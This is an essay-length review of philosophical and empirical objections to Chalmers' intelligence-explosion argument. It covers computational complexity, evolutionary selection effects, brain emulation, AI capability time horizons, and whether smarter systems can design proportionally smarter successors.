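P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose you have a hundred weights and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly one tonne. You can check any selection by adding up at most a hundred numbers. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. There are cleverer methods, but nobody had found one that is guaranteed to be fast.

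Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, meaning that P ≠ NP, but as of 2012 nobody had proved it. The hardest problems in NP, including the one about weights, are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

According to Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon, McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method requires each round of improvement to produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems from an NP-complete class up to a size that grows with the number of rounds. If each round is also quick, such a method would imply P = NP, because one could solve a problem of any size in polynomial time by running the method until it produces a program that can handle that size, then running the program.

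Muehlhauser and Salamon, in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", agree that P probably doesn't equal NP, but reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to meet anything like McDermott's definition. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. People can't solve large NP-complete problems quickly either, so a machine can fail at them and still be far better than us. Muehlhauser sent this answer to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it. This answer doesn't address the shrinking series or the worry that methods may not extend far enough. For those, Muehlhauser referred readers to Chalmers' reply.

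Bringsjord would have his own way to avoid the conclusion of McDermott's theorem. His laboratory's publication list includes his 2017 paper "An Argument For P=NP" (RAIR Lab, 2022).

McDermott's view of human intelligence also helps Chalmers. McDermott thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can produce a civilisation were also the highest possible. We may well be near that lowest level, because our ancestors built cities without first becoming much cleverer than us. Chalmers adds that the space of possible programs is vast. These points make AI++ seem possible, but they don't show that a chain of machines starting with ours would reach it.

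### Aleksander on self-knowledge

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought that existing AI showed how far off human-level AI was. Chalmers answers that this may count against forecasts of years, and perhaps decades, but does little against his own "within centuries". Aleksander's more interesting argument is about design:

1. To design something more intelligent than themselves, people would need complete knowledge of their own minds.
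2. That would require a complete cognitive psychology, which we don't have.
3. So we can't design anything more intelligent than ourselves.

Chalmers denies the first premise. Engineers could emulate a brain by copying its physical processes, without much theory of how it thinks. The theory could come later, since it is much easier to experiment on an emulation than on a living person. Artificial evolution or machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case understanding our own minds would be of little use.

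The reply from emulation is incomplete, because an emulation reaches only the human level and Aleksander's argument is about going beyond it. Chalmers would need the later experiments to teach us enough to improve the emulation, and someone as pessimistic as Aleksander could doubt that they would. So Chalmers's case against Aleksander depends mostly on evolution and machine learning.

The evidence is clearly against Aleksander. The programs that taught themselves chess and Go could beat the people who built them, and those people didn't first work out how grandmasters think. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need anyone to understand why a change works. The developers of large language models can't explain in detail how the models do most of what they do. In all these cases a test of success replaced self-knowledge, so Aleksander's worry would apply only where nobody could supply a test.

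### How far machine learning has extended

In 2010 Chalmers could only argue that learning algorithms ought to be extendible, but there is now some evidence that they are. Developers have since produced a long series of more capable systems by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and by refining the training methods. This is close to Chalmers' definition of an extendible method, although he specified that the method be "easily improved" and these improvements have been expensive.

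METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes the three collections of tasks used. The first covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, the second contains open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours, and the third has 66 small software tasks. Unlike a percentage score, which can't go above 100, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it avoids the problem that Hutter found with intelligence scores that run from zero to one.

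"Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 61-fold increase in less than two and a half years. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

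These figures don't show the gains shrinking, but they can't rule it out. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* offers a competing hypothesis to exponential growth, and a measurement that gives only a lower limit can't decide between the two. A model that succeeds at half of a set of mostly technical tasks isn't AI+. The figures also track improvements that people made to machines, so they support the extension premise much more than the amplification premise. McDermott could accept all of the figures. But his doubts about extendibility depend on the method reaching a limit somewhere, and machine learning has already extended across a large part of the human range with no obvious sign of one.

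## The view that the question is trivial, unserious or a distraction

Some objections to Chalmers' article don't depend on there being a limit that machines can't pass. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises, as Awret notes, but found the conclusion too weak to be interesting. Dennett doubted that people could measure the intelligence that was supposed to explode. He and McDermott thought that other dangers deserved the attention. Bringsjord, in a paper outside the symposium, called belief in the singularity a matter of faith.

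### Hanson's objection that growth will get there anyway

Hanson calls a society intelligent when it does well across a wide range of mental tasks. He argues that curing diseases or ending poverty depends on what a whole civilisation can do, not on how an isolated person would score. By that standard, he thinks we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago on many tasks as they were beyond a mouse. Average IQ scores in rich countries have also risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Hanson concludes that if these trends continue, they will produce superintelligence within a few centuries, and that predicting this doesn't require Good's chain of self-improving machines.

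Chalmers replies that Hanson has ignored the time limit. Three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which he thinks would reach AI+ at best. The arithmetic supports him. If scores follow a normal curve with about two thirds of people between 85 and 115, fewer than ten people alive in 2012 would score above 190. The average person of 2312 would therefore be about as clever as the cleverest people of 2012, which is roughly where AI+ begins. The gap in Chalmers' comparison with a mouse is far larger.

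Hanson's point about economic growth is harder to dismiss. Chalmers grants that this kind of growth is more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to produce a gap like the one between humans and mice within centuries. That took 100,000 years last time, and he says Hanson "gives no argument for this enormous speed-up". But Hanson does argue for it, by pointing out that growth has sped up enormously twice before. The table shows his figures and the number of doublings they imply.

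| Period | What grew | Time to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, over about a million years | Population | 100,000 years | 10 |
| Farming, from 5,000 to 300 years ago | Population | 1,000 years | 5 |
| Industry, last hundred years | World economy | 15 years | 7 |
| Next 300 years at the same rate | World economy | 15 years | 20 |

Over the last 100,000 years, the economy doubled once under foraging, five times under farming, a few times in early industry and seven times in the past century. At the present rate, it would double twenty more times in the next 300 years. If doublings are the right thing to count, the speed-up that Chalmers wanted an argument for has already happened. Hanson also thinks a still faster era could start within a century or so. If it sped growth up as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every few months, and twenty doublings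 would take about five years.

But doublings are a poor measure of intelligence. Much of the growth in the farming era came from having more farmers, not smarter ones. By Hanson's figures, the world economy grew about a hundredfold in the past century, while average IQ scores rose by about 30 points. Hanson suggests that IQ gains might reach even the mouse standard if growth rates speed up again, but IQ would then have to accelerate along with the economy, which it hasn't done so far. Hanson (2000) remarked in a mailing-list post that the graph of rising scores looks linear.

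The conclusion would still be important even if growth alone were enough. Two separate arguments make a forecast more credible than one would, and its consequences are just as large.

Hanson makes a better point in his rejoinder, *When Is "Soon"?*, where he complains that "within centuries" covers very different futures. In one, a single machine in a basement outgrows everybody over a weekend. In another, the whole of civilisation speeds up together, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. He thinks Chalmers claims to be talking about both but relies on the sudden kind when pressed, for example in answering Hanson's view that conflict with machines is an ordinary conflict between generations. Hanson says the important thing is how fast one process goes compared with another. For example, he might not mind a cancer that grew ten times faster if everything else,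 including the search for a cure, went a hundred times faster.

Chalmers partly answers this by pointing out that biological brains won't speed up much, so unenhanced people would fall behind even if the rest of civilisation accelerated evenly. But Hanson is right that the numbered argument doesn't settle whether one machine or a whole economy would pull ahead, and the best response depends heavily on which it is.

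### Dennett on measuring intelligence

In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) reads the target article as a mystery story that reveals its solution only at the end. According to Chalmers, Dennett takes the real subject to be consciousness and makes only one concrete objection to the intelligence explosion, which is that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

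If dogs could write intelligence tests, they would probably include a lot of tracking by smell, and people would do badly. Chalmers' definition of AI++ needs a scale that can rank a mouse, Einstein and a machine that nobody has built. If we choose that scale because it makes us look clever compared with mice, we can't be sure that a higher position on it means anything for minds quite unlike ours.

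Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure still captures something humans care about, so if the argument is sound, its conclusion will matter enormously to us. He adds that the argument may still hold if we use a less anthropocentric measure, one that humans didn't devise.

The first answer seems right. A machine far better than people at designing weapons or vaccines would change our lives, no matter how parochial our reasons are for testing it on those tasks. The answer also fits the version of the argument based on specific capacities, which defines the capacity that explodes along with programming as one we care about.

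The answer about less anthropocentric measures is weaker, because Chalmers says only that the argument *may* survive them. The argument has trouble with Hutter and Legg's definition of intelligence, which is meant not to favour humans but sets an upper limit on intelligence. One could instead divide a system's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. This works for an octopus as well as for a person, but someone still has to decide how to compare systems with different goals.

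Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* records a March 2019 debate in which Dennett and Chalmers returned to the subject before more than 1,200 people. Chalmers guessed that about a hundred billion human minds had existed and said that together they fill only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. This makes it more plausible that much better minds are possible. It also gives Dennett's objection some force, because a scale people worked out in one corner may fit the rest of the space badly.

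### Other things to worry about

According to Chalmers, Dennett thought that our dependence on the Internet was more important than the singularity, and McDermott thought the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Both concluded that it was a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity.

Chalmers replies that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He thinks that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. The thinking might not improve the outcome, but nobody can judge whether it will without first doing a good deal of it.

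This is a good reply to the complaint as Chalmers states it. A hundred people were about one in 70 million of those alive in 2012, and their absence would hardly have slowed work on the climate. The reply answers two stronger versions of the complaint less well.

One version concerns scale. The effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, has since moved some of its giving away from other causes, partly because of the singularity hypothesis. Once money is being moved, somebody has to compare the causes, and the remark about a hundred people no longer helps. Another version concerns timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, because we would know more about the problem later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. But waiting requires knowing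 roughly how long it is safe to wait, which is one of the things Chalmers wanted people to think about.

The other version is that the alarm itself does harm. Dennett's 2015 essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* gives his case in full. He thinks we are handing control to machines that can't think, one sensible step at a time. We already leave arithmetic to calculators and navigation to satellite systems, and once a diagnostic program is provably more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. Dennett sees nothing wrong with this as long as we don't overestimate the machines or let our own skills waste away. But he thinks people always credit such systems with more understanding than they have, so they trust them with tasks they weren't designed for. He also feared that if the Internet crashed, the panic could destroy society within days. In his view,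 talk of superintelligence makes people look for a brilliant machine when the danger comes from "basically clueless machines" with too much authority.

Dennett's danger is real, but it overlaps with Chalmers' subject, whereas climate change competes with it for attention. Someone who studies how far to trust a machine that outperforms its user is working on both Dennett's problem and Chalmers'. As machines become more capable, users have more reason to rely on them and are less able to notice their mistakes, whether or not the machines understand anything.

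People have continued to make this complaint since the symposium. In 2025, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues made a related scientific argument against treating language models as intelligent agents. The novelist Cory Doctorow is blunter in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), where he calls worrying about what to do if AI becomes intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He admits that current techniques are impressive but doesn't think they will lead to intelligence. His charge of distraction depends on that prediction. If there were a fair chance that he was wrong, the worry would be reasonable even if companies also found it useful for marketing.

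On the other side, Toby Ord was sceptical of an intelligence explosion in his 2026 interview but treated it as a question to argue about. In 2012 Chalmers had been asking for a hundred people, and in his 2026 interview with Chris Hayes he described people seriously asking how soon human-level AI might arrive.

### Faith and wagers

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accuse believers in the singularity of fideism, which means resting a belief on faith instead of reason or evidence. In the version published in 2012, with Paul Bello as a third author, they consider events that are weighty, unseen and far removed in time, which Western philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with the miracles of Christianity. They find that belief in the singularity is supported neither by a rationalist argument, which derives its conclusion by strict reasoning,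 nor by an empiricist one, which rests on observation. They conclude that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, but not that it won't happen, and they doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering.

They object that Chalmers' equivalence premise isn't certain, since people might be super-Turing machines. That is true, but a premise can be uncertain without being a matter of faith. A doctor who expects a patient to recover is usually not certain, but isn't relying on faith either. A fairer criticism would be that several plausible premises can lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each of Chalmers' three premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be only 51%.

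Geraci makes a historical version of the religious comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, which traces the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. This origin may explain why the belief appeals to so many people, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true, just as the religious motives of early astronomers have no bearing on the orbits of the planets.

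Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, called his commentary "The Singularity Wager". The title recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance that God exists. Chalmers replies only to Plotnitsky's doubts about whether people can emulate the brain or repeat evolution, and Awret doesn't mention a wager in his summary either.

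Still, Chalmers' remark about a 1% chance looks a little like a bet of this kind, as does his claim in the target article that even a small chance of a singularity is reason enough to think about it. *Beware Pascal's Scams* reproduces a passage in which Nick Szabo warns against movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous stakes. By naive reasoning, he says, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion dollars is worth nearly a million dollars of effort. But nobody knows the odds, and anyone can invent a large enough prize.

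Pascal wanted his wager to make people believe, but Chalmers wants his bet to make some people investigate, which is sensible when the odds are unknown. Bringsjord and his co-authors exclude beliefs adopted because of a wager from their charge, so it doesn't apply to Chalmers' bet. But the 1% chance is only Chalmers' supposition, and a critic who puts it at one in a billion has no reason to accept his bet, though that critic would have to say which premise is so improbable.

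Vinge answered the charge of fideism in a response printed with the 2012 version. He thought pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics, and that the ideal combination of reasoning and experiment is rarely available for predicting technology. He therefore recommended considering several scenarios and watching for signs of each. Bringsjord and his co-authors had complained that nobody explains how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge's minimal example is a much faster version of a machine that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

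The critics had suggested a milestone, a program that could write other programs from simple functions in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought the software of 2012 could probably do this. Zhang and colleagues have since evolved coding agents that made software repairs that look considerably harder. Bringsjord and his co-authors needn't count that as a step towards superintelligence, since they had already said that more information and faster processing add no fundamentally new function. But people aren't relying on faith if they name milestones in advance and lower their expectations when machines miss them.

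## Whether brain emulation or evolution shows that human-level AI can be built

Chalmers supported the equivalence premise with one argument from brain emulation and another from evolution. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) looked for weak points in the argument from evolution, although they were sympathetic to its conclusion. Plotnitsky rejected both arguments.

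### The observation selection effect

The argument from evolution infers from our existence that intelligence can't be extraordinarily hard to produce. This inference is vulnerable to an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced intelligent beings, the beings on that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every planet with life.

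Chalmers' stipulation that evolution worked "nonmiraculously" doesn't remove the problem, because the selection effect makes it harder to know whether that is true.

How much harder depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all evolved intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you should also take your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

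An invented example shows the difference. A universe has a million planets with life, and every civilisation has the same number of members. Under the hypothesis Easy, intelligence evolves on all million planets, while under Hard it evolves on exactly one. Before considering our own existence, we consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

On SSA, the odds don't change, because every member of the reference class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. On SIA, we weight each hypothesis by its number of observers, and Easy becomes a million times as likely as Hard. We would get the same answer by ignoring the selection effect and treating the Earth as a planet picked at random, so SIA restores the argument that the selection effect seemed to refute.

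Our existence doesn't depend on some facts about evolution, such as whether a separate line of animals also became clever. Suppose the chance of this on an inhabited planet is 80% if Easy is true and 20% if Hard is true. Learning that it happened then multiplies the odds of Easy against Hard by four on either assumption.

| Assumption | Odds of Easy to Hard at the start | After learning that we evolved | After learning about the other clever animals |
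|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| SIA | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 4,000,000 to 1 |

If the figure is one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of one in a million, SIA makes Easy 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom write that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard is false. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept such results, but others take them as reasons to reject SIA.

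SIA favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than very easy. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years. If it were very common, we might also expect to see signs of aliens. Moderate difficulty would still support Chalmers's argument.

In his reply, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to SIA. Anyone who fully accepted it would have little reason to worry about selection effects, so he seems to have been unwilling to let the equivalence premise depend on SIA.

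### Clever animals

On SSA, the useful evidence comes from things that didn't have to happen for us to exist. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, use tools too. So it probably wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to get from a worm's nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

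This evidence could mislead us. Octopus brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human intelligence, just as a chess program's methods can't easily be adapted to other tasks. The luck may also lie in something that all these animals inherited. Eyes, for example, have developed in many lines of animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. Similarly, the difficult part might have been developing the first neurons.

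Shulman and Bostrom think the absence of another species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution to that level is hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction, including all the other hominids, and have taken the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually does this, most civilisations will find no other species on their planet as intelligent as they are, even if the last stretch is easy.

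### Hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events are another kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear. Shulman and Bostrom give the figures as about 4 billion years out of 5.5 billion. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically takes to produce intelligence should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less, we would probably have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes much more, intelligence appears only on lucky planets, whose inhabitants necessarily find that it appeared within the habitable period. Carter concluded that intelligent life is probably rare.

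The same reasoning limits the number of lucky events. A "hard step" is a necessary step whose average waiting time is longer than the planet's whole habitable period. Robin Hanson imagined people with one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will seem equally difficult, because each took a fraction of an hour. The time left after the last lock opens will also be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks, so a long time left over suggests that there were few hard steps.

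In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a successful planet finishes *n* hard steps within a fraction *f* of its habitable period is *f* to the power *n*. The Earth has about 1.1 billion years left of a 5.5-billion-year habitable period, so its *f* is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
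| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | about one in 5 billion |

Hanson calculated the 21% figure for seven hard steps. Twenty steps are implausible under this model, and hundreds are practically impossible. It is also very unlikely under the model that more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step that almost every planet fails would defeat the argument from evolution if that step was an improvement in brains. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, it would not be an obstacle to AI, because engineers can build machines that run on electricity without recreating cells. Shulman and Bostrom think the developments that matter for AI probably came after the first nervous systems, the period for which the evidence against extreme difficulty is best.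 They conclude that, under SSA, support for the evolutionary argument is mixed and perhaps moderate.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues proposed that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and some of the predecessors we needed, and each development became possible only when conditions such as the level of oxygen allowed it. We would then have appeared late because the planet changed slowly rather than because we were lucky. Some innovations may also seem to have happened only once because rival lines died out, or because the first species to succeed left no room for others.

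If correct, this alternative model would undermine Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare, and so help Chalmers, but it does not show that the steps were easy. A critic could accept that oxygen delayed the first animals and still think that the evolution of humans from apes took extraordinary luck.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution didn't need much luck, it used an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process by artificial evolution. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers wouldn't have to evolve everything else.

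Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁹ insects with about 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. The computers would have to simulate all 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year. They estimated that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The most powerful supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶.

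Their lower figure seems to be a slip, because their own assumptions multiply out to about 10³⁴. The table shows this product for each kind of simulation. The last column uses their observation that ordinary computers had recently become ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years.

| Detail of the simulated neurons | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for all of them | Years of progress needed from 10¹⁶ |
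|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 | 10³⁴ | 121 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 141 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 161 |
| Neurons simulated in many parts | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 188 |

All of these periods would count as "within centuries" for Chalmers, although Shulman and Bostrom had a single century in mind when they called the requirement out of reach. But there is little reason to expect hardware to keep improving at that rate for so long.

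Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection goes into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep occurring. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so cleverer animals often lose out. Avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between these numbers. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Anyone who agrees with Heylighen that intelligence needs a rich environment would have to add this, and using real robots instead could take millions of years.

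One version of the argument from evolution doesn't involve repeating evolution. On this version, if blind selection could solve the problem, it can't be very difficult, so clever engineers should be able to solve it some other way. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this requires independent grounds for confidence in engineers. Someone with enough of that confidence would expect AI even if intelligence had been extremely hard to evolve, and so wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

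### Plotnitsky on complexity

One of Chalmers' two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate the brain is that they can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as they like. According to Awret, Plotnitsky denied this. As Chalmers presents the objection, the brain may be too complex for people to emulate soon, and the history that produced it may be too complex for artificial evolution to match. In the extreme case, copying a brain exactly might require copying everything that shaped it, back through the history of the universe.

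But Chalmers needs only approximately the same behaviour, and brains themselves vary. A neuron often responds differently when it receives the same signal twice, and people go on thinking after coffee changes the chemistry of their whole brain. If a simulation differs from a brain no more than the brain differs from itself an hour later, the difference shouldn't matter to the simulation's intelligence. Plotnitsky would have to show that intelligence depends on details that ordinary life doesn't disturb and a computer can't reproduce.

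The rest of Chalmers's answer relies on his long timescale. He expects simulated cells and connections by 2100, then allows another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third century for the body and its environment. This would give a complete emulation by about 2300. He considers these assumptions conservative, and he was sceptical of a report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom which suggested that emulation might be possible within decades.

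He finds the evolutionary half of the objection harder to answer, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. He replies that artificial evolution only has to produce an intelligent system, and could do so by a quite different route. He admits he can't prove that a feasible route exists, but says he would be surprised if there were none, given what artificial evolution had achieved in its first few decades.

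*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Landgrebe and Smith, makes a later version of the complexity objection. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. They conclude that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible. The weather is also a complex dynamic system, and no computer can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. But computers can simulate the kind of weather London has, and an emulated brain would only need to think as a person might. Their argument also doesn't rule out machines that reach intelligence without modelling a brain.

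### Why emulation carries the premise

Chalmers took doubts about complexity and selection effects seriously enough to give the argument from evolution "a secondary role" and rely mainly on the argument from emulation. He noted that one sound argument is enough to establish the premise.

Relying on emulation rather than evolution is reasonable, because selection effects don't threaten the argument from emulation. Even if human intelligence evolved by luck, the brain now exists, and people can study and copy it without repeating that luck. But the next step of the argument is harder to support, because emulation by itself doesn't lead to AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans).

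### Emulation and machine learning since 2012

Brain emulation has advanced but is still a long way from a human brain. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. Dorkenwald and colleagues published one for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). That year, Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring in a simple simulation of its whole brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain, with about half a billion connections, and recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in it.

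A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The largest complete wiring diagram grew about 460-fold between 1986 and 2024, and at that rate a human one would arrive around 2107. This extrapolation is weak because it uses only two points, but the date is close to the first stage of Chalmers' schedule. An emulation would also need to include how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Nearly forty years after the worm's diagram appeared, nobody had made a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

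The leading AI systems came from machine learning rather than brain emulation or evolution. Chalmers listed machine learning as another possible route to AI in 2010, but he built neither of his main arguments on it. Large language models are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by brains, but their developers didn't copy the wiring of any particular brain. The models' success at many intellectual tasks is now better evidence for the equivalence premise than anything emulation has produced. Someone who doubts that people will ever emulate a brain can still accept this evidence.

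Machine learning less clearly vindicates the argument from evolution. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure for simulating evolution comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ over a year, more than ten trillion times as many. GPT-4 was not a human-level AI, but the comparison suggests that engineers can avoid much of evolution's work. However, part of the reduction comes from training the model on human writing. Evolution had no such help, so the success of language models doesn't show how likely evolution was to produce minds.

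## Whether smarter systems can design proportionally smarter successors

Whichever method produces human-level AI, what happens afterwards depends on how good machines are at building better machines. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems", which he calls the proportionality thesis. On this thesis, if one designer is more intelligent than another by a certain amount, the best system it can create is more intelligent than the other's best by at least that amount. In his reply, Chalmers limits the claim to systems of a certain class and fixes the amount at δ, the gap between the first AI+ and its creator.

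The amplification premise depends on this thesis, because Chalmers' induction needs every step from AI+ onwards to be at least δ. Without it, we would know only that the first AI+ is a better designer than we are, and its best successor might be only slightly better than it is.

The thesis alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose every designer could only build systems nine tenths as intelligent as itself. A designer at 100 could build a system at 90, and a designer at 110 could build one at 99. The second designer is 10% more intelligent than the first, and its system is 10% more intelligent than the first designer's, so the thesis is true, but each generation is less intelligent than the last. Chalmers therefore also needs people to be able to build something more intelligent than themselves, and for that he relies on his arguments for AI and AI+.

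### How quickly the gains shrink

Chalmers illustrates how his thesis could fail with an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with a steady 10% increase and two cases in between, all starting from an intelligence of 1.

| Size of each gain, starting from 10% | After 10 generations | After 49 | Limit |
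|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2.6 | 107 | none |
| 1% smaller than the last | 2.5 | 42 | about 17,000 |
| 10% smaller than the last | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.65 |
| Half the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steady gains reach it in 49 generations, and gains that halve each generation never come close. The thesis is false in the last three rows, but in one of them, where each gain is 1% smaller than the last, intelligence still passes that level in generation 65. Intelligence reaches that level only if gains shrink by less than about 2% per generation. So the thesis is stricter than the conclusion needs, and an opponent has to show that returns diminish fairly quickly, not just that they diminish.

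### The choice of scale

Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale we use to measure intelligence. Suppose three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121. Each scores 10% above its creator, as the thesis requires. If we replace every score with its logarithm, we get 2, 2.0414 and 2.0828. The machines' order and abilities are unchanged, but the second machine now scores 2.07% above its creator and the third only 2.03% above its own. The percentage keeps falling with each generation, so the thesis fails on the logarithmic scale.

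The thesis would hold on the logarithmic scale if it counted differences instead of percentages, because each generation adds the same 0.0414. But a hundredfold rise would then appear as a move from 2 to 4, and it would be unclear whether 4 amounts to superintelligence. Chalmers defends the thesis only for an intuitive measure of intelligence. This is a weak point, because the argument needs the percentage increase to be the same in every generation, and few people have intuitions precise enough to say whether one machine is 10% or 2% more intelligent than another.

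### Turing and the average human

Chalmers names three ways the thesis might fail. There may be upper limits on intelligence. Returns may diminish, as in the table. Or greater intelligence may not bring greater skill at design, so that a smarter system is no better at building successors.

Chalmers is most concerned about diminishing returns, but he argues that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10%. As evidence, he points out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average human designs nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design ability is relatively small.

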